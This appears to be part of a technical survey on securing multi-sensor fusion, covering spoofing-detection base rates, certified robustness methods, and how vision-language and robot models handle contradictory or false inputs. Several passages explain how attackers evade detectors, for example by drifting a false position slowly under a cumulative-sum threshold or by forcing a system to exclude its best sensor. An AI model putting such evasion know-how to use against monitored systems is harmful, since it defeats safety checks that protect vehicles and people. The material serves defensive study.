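Only 99 of about 1,099 alarms, or 9%, are correct. The monitor is very accurate, but minutes without an attack are so common that the small share it wrongly flags outnumbers all the attacks.

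The same calculation for the detectors described above gives much lower figures. The table treats each decision separately.

| Detector | Attacks detected | False alarms | Correct alarms if 1 in 10,000 is an attack | Correct alarms if 1 in 100 is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The monitor in the example | 99% | 0.1% | 9% | 91% |
| GNSS against networks and motion sensors, simulated city drives | 88% | 5% | 0.2% | 15% |
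| Odd-one-out on KITTI, lidar depth attacked | 98% | 3.8% | 0.3% | 21% |

An alarm is more likely to be correct near a conflict zone, where false GPS signals are common, than elsewhere. A system could adjust its alarm threshold based on its location, but a spoofed receiver may report the wrong location.

Requiring two monitors to agree helps greatly if their errors are independent. Two copies of the example monitor would then detect 98% of attacks and give one false alarm in a million minutes without an attack, so 99% of their joint alarms would be correct. Real monitors rarely have independent errors, because a tunnel or a snowstorm can trigger both. Repeated alarms from one monitor are even less independent. The GNSS detector makes a decision every second, so a 5% false alarm rate means an average of three false alarms a minute. Liu and Papadimitratos did not study how to combine successive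 alarms.

High accuracy on a test dataset doesn't show that a classifier will be reliable in service. *GNSS/GPS Spoofing and Jamming Identification Using Machine Learning and Deep Learning* (Ghanbarzadeh, Soleimani and Soleimani, 2025) reports about 99% accuracy in classifying jamming, on a dataset where only one of the six classes is a signal without jamming. In service, nearly every signal would belong to that class, and the overall accuracy doesn't show how often the classifier mistakes such a signal for a jammed one. Marata and colleagues say that such classifiers work reliably only on interference similar to their training data, and an attacker has every reason to use a different kind.

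### Patient attackers and consistent lies

Sensors disagree even when none is being deceived, so every comparison needs a tolerance, and an attacker can use all of it. If GNSS has an error of 5 m and a Wi-Fi position 30 m, their difference has a standard deviation of 30.4 m. To keep false alarms to 0.1% of the time, the limit has to be about 100 m. Averaging over time doesn't remove a constant error, such as a Wi-Fi position that stays 30 m off along a whole street because of an outdated map of transmitters.

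An attacker can also evade an accumulated test by shifting the false position slowly. In the cumulative sum, an average innovation below k standard deviations doesn't build up. With k = 0.25 and the filter from the earlier example, this allows a drift of 0.56 cm per reading, or 0.895 m in 160 seconds at one reading per second. Lowering k would reduce the allowed drift but cause more false alarms. A reference that the attacker can't move, such as a mapped landmark or an authenticated range, is more useful because it limits the total offset, not just its speed.

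Comparing sensors with one another doesn't reveal a deception if the false inputs agree. When two boards hid a sedan in the test by Zhu, Miao and colleagues, the camera, lidar and radar usually all missed the car. A system might still detect the deception if a car it had been tracking vanished from all three sensors at once on an open road. But in that test the boards were in place from the start, so the system had no earlier track of the car.

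## How far can training and robustness certificates protect a fusion model?

Training can prepare a fusion model for missing sensors and some kinds of false data. A robustness certificate proves that no attack within a defined set can change the output beyond a fixed limit. So far, certificates for models with several inputs cover narrow sets, such as eight altered video frames or a car turned by up to 30°, but not a jammed radar or a replaced satellite signal.

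### Training with missing sensors

Modality dropout removes whole inputs at random during training, so that the model learns to work with whatever remains. For two sensors, training minimises

average over examples and masks of L(y, f(m₁x₁, m₂x₂))

where x₁ and x₂ are the sensors' inputs, f is the network, y is the correct answer and L is the error. Each mask m is 1 if the sensor is present and 0 if it is missing.

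The choice of masks affects what the model learns. If a designer removes camera, lidar and radar independently, each 20% of the time, the model trains with all three 51% of the time but with radar alone only 3% of the time, so it trains least on some of the hardest cases. How long sensors are missing during training also matters. The body-motion model described earlier trained with short gaps in its foot sensors and failed when they were missing for a whole recording.

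Dropout can make a model less accurate when every sensor works. In the earlier example of two sensors that both report z exactly, any weights that add up to 1 give z exactly when both sensors work. If training removes each sensor in 20% of examples, but never both at once, the error is smallest when both weights are 0.57. The model then overestimates z by 14% when both sensors work and underestimates it by 43% when one is missing.

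Training with missing sensors can lower accuracy on clean data because one set of weights has to serve every combination of sensors. A model that knows which sensors are present can use weights of 0.5 and 0.5 for two sensors and 1 for one, without losing accuracy. In practice the loss can be small. Grace-BEV, trained with sensors randomly missing, scored almost the same on clean data as the ordinary BEVFusion.

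Masking removes some readings during training but leaves the rest genuine, so it doesn't teach the model to discount false ones. If two sensors each have a weight of 0.5, a false offset of 50 m in one moves the estimate by 25 m. If the attacker also jams the other sensor, the model gives the false reading full weight, as it learned to do in training, and the estimate moves by 50 m.

Modality dropout is still useful if another check identifies the false sensor. The system can then remove that sensor's input without the collapse seen in six of ten camera-lidar detectors when they lost their lidar.

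### Adversarial training with several sensors

Adversarial training puts false readings into the training data. It chooses the network's weights to minimise

average over examples of the maximum, over (δ₁, δ₂) in S, of L(y, f(x₁ + δ₁, x₂ + δ₂))

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the attacker's changes and S is the set of changes the designer allows. For each batch of examples, the procedure searches for the most damaging changes in S, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error they cause.

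The designer must decide whether S contains attacks on one particular sensor, on either sensor, or on both at once. This choice matters a lot in the earlier radar-camera example, where the normal errors are 5 m and 20 m. Suppose an attacker can shift the radar reading by up to 10 m and the camera reading by up to 30 m, and training chooses the radar weight that minimises the largest shift in the estimate.

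| Attacks used in training | Radar's weight | Shift if radar is attacked | Shift if camera is attacked | Shift if both are | Normal error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.94 | 9.4 m | 1.8 m | 11.2 m | 4.85 m |
| Radar only | 0 | 0 m | 30 m | 30 m | 20 m |
| Camera only | 1 | 10 m | 0 m | 10 m | 5 m |
| Either sensor | 0.75 | 7.5 m | 7.5 m | 15 m | 6.25 m |
| Both at once | 1 | 10 m | 0 m | 10 m | 5 m |

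Training on radar attacks alone makes the model ignore the radar, its better sensor, and leaves it fully exposed to camera attacks. Wang, Wu and colleagues saw a milder version of this in real networks, where training on camera attacks increased vulnerability to lidar attacks. Training on attacks against either sensor, one at a time, gives the lowest worst-case error when only one sensor is attacked, which is also the aim of Kim and Ghosh's loss. But it increases the error when there is no attack, and it does worse than training on joint attacks if the attacker reaches both sensors.

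In the tests of the odd-one-out network, a gated model trained on single-sensor attacks did far better under attack than an ordinary fusion model, but a false input still did much more harm than a missing one.

Training on one kind of attack may not protect against another. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe how adversarial training stopped single-step attacks, and researchers then developed multi-step ones. Training on these stronger attacks has held up better. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *MMCert*, report that most uncertified defences broke under attacks designed for them, and name adversarial training as the one exception.

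Even so, good results after adversarial training are not a proof, because the search may not have found the worst change.

### How a majority vote becomes a certificate

Some certification methods trace the range of possible values through every layer of a network. According to Cullen and colleagues, these methods require special training and take too much computation for large networks. The multi-sensor certificates described below instead come from running an ordinary network on many randomly altered copies of the input.

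In randomised smoothing, the alteration is random noise. The system classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. Two similar inputs produce largely overlapping collections of noisy copies, so a small change to the input can change only a limited share of the votes. If a share p of the copies gives the answer "vehicle", an attacker who changes the input by a distance d can't reduce that share below

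Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.95 and σ = 0.25, "vehicle" keeps its majority for any d up to 0.25 × 1.645 = 0.41.

The distance d is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning a single black pixel white gives a distance of 1, so this certificate doesn't cover it.

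### A subsampling example

MMCert removes data instead of adding noise. Each copy keeps a fixed number of randomly chosen parts from each modality, such as pixels or video frames. If modality i has nᵢ parts, a copy keeps kᵢ of them and the attacker alters rᵢ, the share of copies with no altered part is

h = product over i of C(nᵢ − rᵢ, kᵢ) / C(nᵢ, kᵢ)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k parts from n. The attacker can change a vote only if the copy contains an altered part, so at most a share 1 − h of the votes can change. In the worst case, the winning answer loses that share and the runner-up gains it. The winner is safe if its lead is at least 2(1 − h).

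Suppose a camera image has 20 parts and a lidar scan has 10 points. Each copy keeps two camera parts and one lidar point. Without an attack, "vehicle" gets 80% of the votes and "clear road" gets 15%.

| Camera parts altered | Lidar points altered | Copies with no altered part | "Vehicle", at least | "Clear road", at most | Certified? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 81% | 61% | 34% | Yes |
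| 3 | 0 | 71.6% | 51.6% | 43.4% | Yes |
| 0 | 3 | 70% | 50% | 45% | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | 64.4% | 44.4% | 50.6% | No |
| 3 | 3 | 50.1% | 30.1% | 64.9% | No |
| 0 | 10 | 0% | 0% | 100% | No |

In the first row, for example, h = (171/190) × (9/10) = 0.81, so "vehicle" loses at most 19 points and "clear road" gains at most 19.

The model withstands three altered camera parts or three altered lidar points, but the proof fails if the attacker alters both sets together. Separate certificates for each sensor therefore don't guarantee protection against a joint attack. The proof also fails if the attacker replaces the whole lidar scan, because every copy then contains a false point and no lead in the vote would be large enough.

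### What MMCert certifies

Wang, Fu and colleagues tested the method on recognising emotions from short video clips with sound. Each clip has 108 image frames and 79,380 sound samples. The method makes 100 copies of the clip, each keeping only five frames and 1,000 sound samples, and takes a vote among the model's answers for the copies. When an attacker could alter any eight frames and any eight sound samples, the model gave a correct and certified answer for more than 40% of the clips. Randomised ablation, an earlier method that draws from a single merged list of frames and sound samples, certified none of the clips.

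The protection is very uneven between the two inputs, because eight image frames last about a quarter of a second while eight sound samples last less than half a millisecond.

The number of copies also limits the result. A vote of 100 copies gives an estimate of the true vote shares, so at the paper's confidence level even a unanimous vote proves a lead of only about 83 percentage points. With eight altered parts in each modality, MMCert needs a lead of 78 points and randomised ablation needs 92. Randomised ablation therefore couldn't certify any clip with 100 copies, and the difference between the two methods might shrink with more copies.

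The same calculation shows that attacks which only delete parts are easier to certify against, because every remaining part is genuine. The table gives the results for ten parts in each modality.

| Attack on ten frames and ten sound samples | Lead required | Clips correct and certified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altering them | 93 points | 0% |
| Adding false ones | 78 points | More than 40% |
| Deleting them | 46 points | More than 60% |

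More copies would help with ten altered parts, but not with twelve, because the required lead then exceeds 100 points.

The second task was to find the road surface in a colour image and a depth image, each with 465,750 pixels. Each copy kept 9,000 colour pixels and 1,000 depth pixels. These settings can certify at most about 30 altered pixels in each image by the formula, however many copies vote.

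A designer can certify robustness against larger attacks by keeping fewer parts of the input, but the network then has less information. Wang, Fu and colleagues had to train their networks on inputs with at least 95% of the data removed, because the usual training gave poor accuracy on sparse copies. They also advise keeping a smaller share of whichever modality an attacker can alter more easily. A vote over 100 copies requires 100 runs of the network for each input.

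### COMMIT and cars that turn or move

*COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) certifies detection of a car ahead when it turns by up to 30° either way or stands anywhere between 10 and 15 m away. Such a movement changes thousands of pixels and lidar points at once, too many for a certificate that limits the number altered. *COMMIT* instead sets limits on the angle or the distance, because either number describes the whole change.

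The method divides the 60° range into 600 steps of 0.1° and runs the detector on 1,000 noisy copies of the camera and lidar data at each step. It then has to cover the angles between the steps. Let M be the largest change in a sensor's data between any angle and the nearest tested one, and σ the noise added to that sensor. The median confidence at every angle is at least as high as the lowest value, over all tested angles, of a certain lower percentile. That percentile is

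Φ(−√((M/σ for the camera)² + (M/σ for the lidar)²))

If the two ratios are 0.3 and 0.4, the square root is 0.5 and the percentile is the 31st. If the 31st percentile of the confidence is above 0.8 at every tested angle, the median confidence is above 0.8 at every angle in the range.

Huang, Li and colleagues applied this to 62 simulated scenes for each type of movement. The table gives the share of scenes in which they could certify a confidence of at least 0.8, and the share in which they could certify at least 50% overlap between the predicted and true boxes.

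| Detector | Turned up to 30°: detected | Turned up to 30°: box correct | 10–15 m away: detected | 10–15 m away: box correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MonoCon (camera) | 76% | 0% | 27% | 0% |
| SECOND (lidar) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs (both) | 50% | 53% | 61% | 48% |
| FocalsConv (both) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The fusion model CLOCs is the only detector with a certified result in every column of Huang, Li and colleagues' results table. But the camera-only MonoCon did better than CLOCs at detecting turned cars and better than FocalsConv, another fusion model, at detecting cars at different distances. The paper's conclusion that current fusion models are more robust than single-sensor ones is therefore too general.

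A certified score of zero can mean that the detector fails or only that the proof is weak. For cars turned by up to 10°, FocalsConv's certified score was zero, even though a search in 0.01° steps found no angle at which its box was wrong. For angles up to 15°, the search found a wrong box in every scene.

The certified detectors had trained on noisy data, so the experiment also shows whether training on one disturbance helps against another. The table gives the share of scenes in which the search found no angle that pushed the confidence below 0.8, for both the certified detectors and the ordinary versions.

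| Detector and range of angles | Ordinary detector | Trained on noise, with median vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MonoCon, up to 30° | 32% | 81% |
| CLOCs, up to 20° | 100% | 50% |
| CLOCs, up to 30° | 3% | 50% |
| SECOND, up to 10° | 19% | 0% |

The benefit of noise therefore didn't carry over reliably. The comparison changes both the training and the voting, so it can't show which caused each gain or loss.

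Certifying one scene for rotated cars takes 600,000 runs of the detector, which would take more than eight hours at 20 runs a second. Engineers would do this before deployment, so the certificates apply only to the scenes they tested, not to those the car encounters later. The tested scenes came from one simulated town, with camera images of only 64 × 87 pixels.

The proof also assumes that no two positions within a tiny interval of movement differ more than the positions at its ends. Huang, Li and colleagues checked this on random examples but did not prove it.

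### Certifying changes of different kinds

Joint certificates are harder to obtain when one input is continuous, like pixel brightness, and the other is made of separate items, like words. Delattre, Wu and colleagues solved this in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) by calculating the worst case for changes to both inputs together. They tested the method on a filter that flags harmful combinations of pictures and text, and on census data. They suggest using it for sensor fusion but did not test that.

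The joint certificate covered almost as much as separate ones. Across 100 selected examples, with one word fragment added to the text, it allowed an average change of 3.76 in the picture, compared with 3.99 for a method that protects only the picture. A method like MMCert certified nothing on this task, because the harm came from the combination of picture and text, and randomly removing parts of them destroyed that combination.

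The certified distances look much larger than the 0.41 calculated earlier, mainly because the filter flags an input if more than about one noisy copy in 22,000 looks harmful, rather than requiring a majority. With σ = 1, an input with half of its copies flagged would have a certified distance of 3.9 under this rule, compared with zero under a majority vote. A car that used the same rule to brake for obstacles would probably brake constantly.

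Certification took about 500 seconds per input on an H100 GPU, compared with 156 seconds for the picture alone. A faster version took 44 seconds but certified smaller changes.

These methods also certify a single decision rather than a whole system. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that certificates suit individual perception components best and that certifying multimodal fusion end to end remains difficult.

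### How certified changes compare with real attacks

Most physical attacks are far larger than the changes these certificates allow. In an image 1,242 pixels wide with an 80° field of view, a printed patch half a metre square covers about 1,400 pixels at 10 m. With its road settings, MMCert can cover changes to about 30 pixels. If the patch changes each pixel by 0.5, the total distance is about 19, or 45 times the certified distance of 0.41 in the smoothing example.

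Blur and jamming are harder to certify against because they change nearly every value. The vertical blur that Zhou and colleagues applied to camera-radar models alters most of the picture, and noise jamming affects every radar reading in the jammed band. A certificate that holds only when a limited number of readings are altered doesn't cover either.

COMMIT covers large changes in which the car has really turned and both sensors measure it correctly. Its certificate doesn't cover a spoofer who makes the lidar show a car at 32 m while the camera shows it at 25 m, because COMMIT assumes that the same movement explains both inputs.

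Lidar injection is a closer match, because it can succeed with few false points. Hallyburton and colleagues created ghost vehicles with fewer than 20 false points on average. To certify a model against 20 added points using MMCert's method, each copy could keep at most about 3.5% of the lidar scan. A real car that returned 238 points, as one did in their experiment, would then have only about eight points in each copy, so the detector could miss real cars.

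A false input can also have a valid certificate. Cullen and colleagues stress that a certificate measures how far an input is from one with a different answer, and does not show that the current answer is correct. If a strong false echo makes the model detect a vehicle in nearly every noisy copy of the input, that false detection gets a large certificate. They add that an attacker who can read the certificates learns where to look for attacks that might succeed, so only trusted users should have access to them.

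An attack may cause no harm even when certification fails. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that a false reading matters physically only if its effects survive fusion, tracking and planning. But certifying each frame separately doesn't rule out an attack that builds up over many frames, such as a ghost object that moves slowly towards the car.

A system in which three detectors vote, each using its own sensor, can be certified against the complete replacement of one sensor's signal. Whatever signal the attacker sends, it can change only one vote, so a unanimous decision would still win two to one. This is the 2f + 1 rule described earlier, and it helps only if each detector is accurate enough alone. In the comparison of missing sensors, the single-sensor detectors scored well below the best fusion model, so using separate detectors would give up much of fusion's accuracy.

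## What do vision-language models do when their inputs disagree?

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures, and a vision-language-action model outputs robot movements. In tests from 2025 and 2026, both kinds often treated contradictory inputs as if they agreed. Which input they followed depended on the model, the task and even the order of the inputs. Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions about pictures and documents or from simulated robot arms, and none comes from a sensor system in service.

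### Pictures and text in one sequence

These models cut a picture into small squares and turn each square into a token, a list of numbers in the same format they use for pieces of words. Picture tokens and text tokens then form one sequence, and the attention mechanism described earlier sets how much weight each one gets.

Suppose a picture shows a blue car, the caption calls it red, and the question asks for its colour. If the caption's word "red" gets a matching score of 3 and five picture tokens on the car get 1 each, the caption's share of the weight is

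e³ / (e³ + 5e¹) = 20.1 / 33.7 ≈ 60%

The score measures how well a token matches the question, not how likely it is to be true. A Kalman filter has a stated variance for each source, but this mechanism has none. A real model has many attention layers and can learn to discount doubtful text, but only if its training rewards that.

Sensor readings can also enter a model as text. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a version of the robot model π0.5 that receives the arm's position in its text prompt.

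### False descriptions of a picture

In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on 5,500 questions about photographs, documents, mathematical figures and webpages. For most questions, GPT-4o wrote one description that supported the right answer and one that supported a wrong answer. The researchers warned the models in the prompt that the text might contain errors.

The table gives results from March 2025 for everyday photographs. "Text preference" is the share of the model's answers that followed the text when it was given both the picture and the text, excluding answers that matched neither. It covers only cases where the model gave different answers from the picture alone and the text alone.

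| Model | Correct, picture only | Correct, with a false description | Text preference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet | 67% | 68% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 71% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku | 50% | 26% | 83% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 86% | 51% | 29% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79% | 29% | 86% |

False text affected the two larger commercial models much less than the others, though GPT-4o's accuracy on mathematical figures still fell from 59% to 41%. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy fell by 35 points despite its low text preference, probably because false text often led it to give a third answer that neither the image nor the text supported.

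The webpage test is the closest to a real attack, because phishing sites can put a false brand name in their code. When the code named the wrong brand, Molmo-7B-D's accuracy at identifying the brand fell from 87% to 41%, while GPT-4o's stayed at about 90%.

When their inputs disagreed, models tended to follow whichever one they answered from more confidently when given it alone. This resembles a gate that gives cleaner signals more weight, and both can be misled by an input that is clear but false.

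Deng and colleagues suggest that models prefer text because they are trained on far more text-only examples (N) than examples with pictures (M). Their bound on the model's error includes the term N/(N + M) × ε for inputs with pictures and M/(N + M) × ε for text alone, where ε measures how much the two kinds of data differ. With nine text-only examples for each one with a picture, these terms are 0.9ε and 0.1ε. But a bound on error doesn't prove that a model will prefer text.

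### Newer models and the order of inputs

In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found no fixed preference for text over images of text. They gave each model two passages that contradicted each other and the model's own knowledge, one as ordinary text and the other as an image.

The table is calculated from their September 2026 results. Of the consistent answers that followed either source, it shows the share that followed the image. The two passages in ConflictQA are completely different, while those in NQ-Swap differ mainly in the answer.

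| Model | ConflictQA, image first | ConflictQA, text first | NQ-Swap, image first | NQ-Swap, text first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90% | 92% | 52% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51% | 82% | 52% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 40% | 53% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16% | 87% | 67% | 65% |
| InternVL3-8B | 3% | 79% | 26% | 61% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 2% | 3% | 11% | 12% |

On ConflictQA, changing the order of the sources reversed the preference of eight of the 13 models, and seven of those eight moved towards whichever source came last. Deng and colleagues found the opposite in Phi3.5, which followed text more when the text came first. An engineer therefore can't rely on input order alone to make a model favour the more reliable sensor.

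How images are prepared can matter as much as order. Qwen2.5-VL at first followed evidence slightly more often when it was presented as an image than as text. When Lee and colleagues resized and cropped the images the way LLaVA does, without retraining the model, it followed evidence about twice as often when it was presented as text than as an image.

These "images" were pictures of written passages, so the results may not carry over to photographs or sensor data, and the two studies don't strictly contradict each other. *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?* (2025) used photographs with false captions to test whether models could report only the source they were asked about. Almost all of them were less accurate when the other source disagreed.

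### Thermal, lidar and radar data

Few studies have gone beyond ordinary pictures and text. *ThermEval* (Shrivastava and Goel, 2026) tested 25 models on roughly 55,000 questions about thermal images. The models consistently failed at reasoning about temperature, did worse when the image's colour scale changed, and often gave fixed answers or answers that were likely from language alone. The study didn't test conflicting inputs, but a model that can't read a thermal image has little basis for using it to correct a false caption.

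*DepthVision* (2025) used recorded camera and lidar data from driving, neither of which was falsified. It turns lidar points into a synthetic picture so that a vision-language model can answer questions about scenes too dark for the camera, such as one with an unlit vehicle. None of the studies in this section tested radar or passive radio data, and none tested a model that controls a vehicle. Li and colleagues, whose survey draws on more than 500 papers, list the fragility of multimodal fusion among the field's overlooked problems.

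### Asking for a check, and training on contradictions

The simplest remedy is to ask the model to check its inputs. In *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried this with questions that contradict the picture, such as asking the colour of a ball when the picture shows only a surfing dog. The model should say that there is no ball. The table gives the share of answers in their July 2025 results that GPT-4o models judged to have wrongly accepted the question's assumption.

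| Model | Unmodified | Told to check the picture | Fine-tuned | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 57% | – | – |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 67% | 50% | 43% | 31% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 48% | 37% | 32% | 20% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 41% | 60% | 33% | 17% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 71% | 70% | 70% | 57% |

The instruction helped two of these models, made no real difference to two others and made the smallest one worse. Lee and colleagues had a similar problem with GPT-5.4. When the image came first, asking the model to consider text and images jointly raised the share of answers that followed the image from 51% to 86%.

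Training the model works better, either by fine-tuning it on correct answers to contradictory questions or by using reinforcement learning to reward answers that match the reference. Reinforcement learning gave the lowest rates but was less stable. InstructBLIP lost about three-quarters of its score on two standard benchmarks, while Qwen2-VL-7B lost almost nothing on most.

Every question in this test contradicts its picture, so a model that always objected would get a perfect score. The benchmark scores help detect such a model, as do Deng and colleagues' tests with true descriptions. They fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B on only 1,000 examples, some with true text and some with false. Its accuracy rose from 51% to 83% with false descriptions but fell from 93% to 87% with true ones. The gains were much smaller on mathematical figures, which were absent from the training examples.

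Training a model to resist misleading images can leave it biased toward whichever input comes second. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B in this way, and when the text came first, the share of answers that followed the image fell only from 87% to 76%. When the image came first, the model still followed the text about five times as often as the image.

A more targeted method changes a model's attention while the model runs. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, found that some attention heads (separate attention calculations within a layer) push a model towards false text and others counteract this. Their method suppresses the first group only when it detects a conflict. Among the methods they compared that need no retraining, it reduced errors the most, but it can't help with conflicts it fails to detect.

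### Instructions that contradict the scene

Robot models pose a further problem because the robot acts on their wrong answers. Most of the tests use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects.

In *ConflictVLA-Bench*, Hou, Wu and Chang (2026) gave eight models 1,413 impossible instructions. Some contradicted themselves, while others named an absent object, assumed a false position or asked for something physically impossible. The team also had each model perform the original, valid task from the same starting position to record a normal movement for comparison.

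The impossible instructions reduced completion of the original task by 17 to 56 percentage points. Even when a model failed, it often approached the original object along much the same path and moved almost as much, which Hou and colleagues call "Failed Persistence". The drop in completion therefore didn't mean that the models had noticed the problem and stopped. Instructing models to check the task first and hold back if something was wrong didn't reliably help, and it made some models worse at valid tasks.

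The models may behave this way because the training scenes often reveal the task. *LangForce* (2026) trained a robot model without any instructions, which still succeeded in 44.6% of trials on 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model that received them. When the scene reveals the task, training gives the model no reason to use the instruction, as with the second input in the linear model of two identical sensors. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a model told to pick up a bottle of salad dressing reached for the bottle's usual place after the researchers had removed the bottle. It also carried out the normal task when they replaced the instruction with random letters.

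Instructions affect what some models do, so *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is too general in concluding that models tend to ignore them completely. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) removed the instruction from π0.5, and its success rate fell from 91% to 32% on tasks that the objects made fairly obvious, and from 93% to 6% on ambiguous ones. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) found two kinds of shortcut. When the instruction named a different object in a familiar scene, three of six models still went to the original task's location. The π models went to where the newly named object had been in training, even if it was no longer there. The instruction affects the π models' movement, but the current image doesn't correct it.

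### Blocked and frozen cameras

Suh and colleagues tested two robot models, π0.5 and GR00T, with one of their two cameras either black or frozen on an old picture. The table gives their September 2026 results for π0.5, with 150 simulated trials per row and the fault present from the start.

| Camera input | Task completed | Another object moved | Joint speed limit exceeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
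| Both cameras normal | 95% | 2% | 0% |
| Room camera black | 23% | 14% | 0% |
| Room camera frozen | 3% | 39% | 85% |
| Wrist camera black | 21% | 5% | 0% |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0% | 43% | 38% |

A frozen picture did more damage than a black one, just as a jammed sensor that keeps sending data can do more harm than one that sends none. With the wrist camera frozen, the arm's commands were almost normal for the first 20 steps but essentially unrelated to the normal ones by steps 50 to 79.

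When the wrist camera was black, removing the arm's own position reading cut success from 21% to zero. When the wrist picture was frozen, the reading correctly showed the arm moving while the picture showed it still, but success was about zero with or without the reading. The arm also touched other objects more often with the reading, in 19.5% of steps compared with 12.6% without it.

Suh and colleagues removed the position reading but never falsified it, so their results don't show what a false one would do.

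The camera faults were repeated on a real arm, with ten trials each. The arm succeeded nine times with the room camera black, five times with that camera frozen, and never with a wrist-camera fault. In two of the nine successes, it touched something it shouldn't have.

Training with black pictures in 20% of the examples raised success with a frozen room camera from 3% to 53%. Another remedy replaces the faulty camera's tokens with their average over normal training pictures. With the room camera black, this raised success from 23% to 65%, but it also raised the share of trials in which the arm disturbed another object from 7% to 13%. The model may process the average tokens as if they came from a valid picture, so the arm moves more freely even though the room camera provides no information about what is there.

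### Does a model that recognises a conflict act on it?

Vision-language models that recognise a conflict between their inputs do not reliably act on it, although the evidence is indirect. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* trained a simple classifier on the internal features of several robot models. The classifier identified the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy, even though the models' behaviour changed little with the instruction. Information can therefore be present inside a model without affecting its movements. However, containing information about an instruction is different from recognising a contradiction, and none of these studies asked the same model to describe a conflict and then checked whether its arm stopped.

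A model that can reject an instruction may do so too soon. *VLN-NF* (2026) sent simulated robots to find objects that were sometimes absent. Simply adding a "not found" action could make a robot give up before it had searched properly.

### A separate check before the robot moves

A program outside the model can compare the inputs, so the model doesn't have to notice a conflict itself. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActFovea*, built one for π0, another robot model. It uses the arm's joint positions and recent commands to calculate where the gripper should appear in each picture, then checks whether the picture matches. If the arm has moved but the picture hasn't changed, the picture is probably old.

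The program repairs the input if it can and otherwise stops the arm. The table gives success rates from July 2026 on 40 simulated tasks.

| Disturbance | Without the check | With the check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pattern laid over part of the picture | 49.3% | 90.3% |
| Delayed pictures with current position readings | 76.2% | 86.0% |
| Gradual drift added to the model's commands | 83.1% | 90.1% |

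With frozen pictures, the program stopped the arm safely in every trial. It also didn't reduce success when there was no disturbance.

The large gain against overlaid patterns depends on how the team made them. Each pattern was partly transparent and appeared only after a clean start. If P is the altered picture, Q the pattern and α its opacity, the program recovers the original as

(P − αQ) / (1 − α)

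If the pattern is opaque, nothing of the original remains, so α is 1 and the formula divides by zero. A pattern present from the start would also leave no clean picture for estimating Q and α.

The check also uses the joint readings as its reference. If an attacker falsified those readings, a correct picture would appear wrong, and the program might alter it or stop the arm unnecessarily. Yu and colleagues did not test this case.

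## What should a system do when it can no longer trust a sensor, and how is that tested?

A system that no longer trusts a sensor can exclude it, give it less weight, continue on the others, slow down or stop, or hand control to a person. Each response has drawbacks, even when the suspicion is correct. An attacker who knows which response to expect can provoke it. For example, if a car stops whenever its sensors disagree, an attacker can stop it by making them disagree.

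### Excluding a sensor or giving it less weight

The accuracy lost by excluding a sensor depends on which sensors remain. In the earlier example of a radar with a 5 m error and a camera with a 20 m error, dropping the camera raises the fused error from 4.85 m to 5 m, while dropping the radar raises it to 20 m.

An attacker may want the system to drop its best sensor. If the system excludes whichever of three sensors disagrees with the other two, an attacker who falsifies two of them consistently can get the unaffected one excluded. A sensor can also stay excluded after the disturbance has ended. The lidar-GPS method of Dai and colleagues ignores GPS for up to three minutes after an alarm, so a brief disturbance every three minutes could keep GPS out of use indefinitely.

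A milder response is to raise the sensor's stated error. If the system raises the radar's stated error from 5 m to 50 m, a false offset of 50 m in the radar reading moves the fused estimate by 7 m instead of 47 m. But if the radar was working correctly, the fused error rises from 4.85 m to about 17 m.

Greater uncertainty widens a Kalman filter's gate, so doubt about one sensor can let through a larger false reading from another. It also means the planning software needs more room. A car 1.9 m wide in a 3.5 m lane has 0.8 m to spare on each side. If the planner has to keep three standard deviations of position error inside that margin, the standard deviation can't exceed 27 cm.

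### Navigating without satellites

An aircraft that has excluded GNSS can continue on its inertial sensors, but only for a limited time. A constant acceleration error b causes a position error of about ½bt² after time t. If b is 0.001 m/s², roughly a ten-thousandth of gravity, the position is off by 1.8 m after one minute, 45 m after five and 180 m after ten. Over longer flights this error grows more slowly, because a wrong position also changes the calculated direction of gravity, which pushes the estimate back toward the true position, but rotation errors still make the position drift.

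To remove the drift, the system needs another measurement of position. A camera can provide one if the software compares its picture of the ground with a stored map image. The software tries many shifts (u, v) and picks the one that maximises

C(u, v) = Σ I(i, j) × M(i + u, j + v)

where I is the brightness of the camera image at pixel (i, j) and M is the brightness of the map, both adjusted for overall brightness and contrast. The best shift gives the aircraft's position on the map, with an error that doesn't grow over time.

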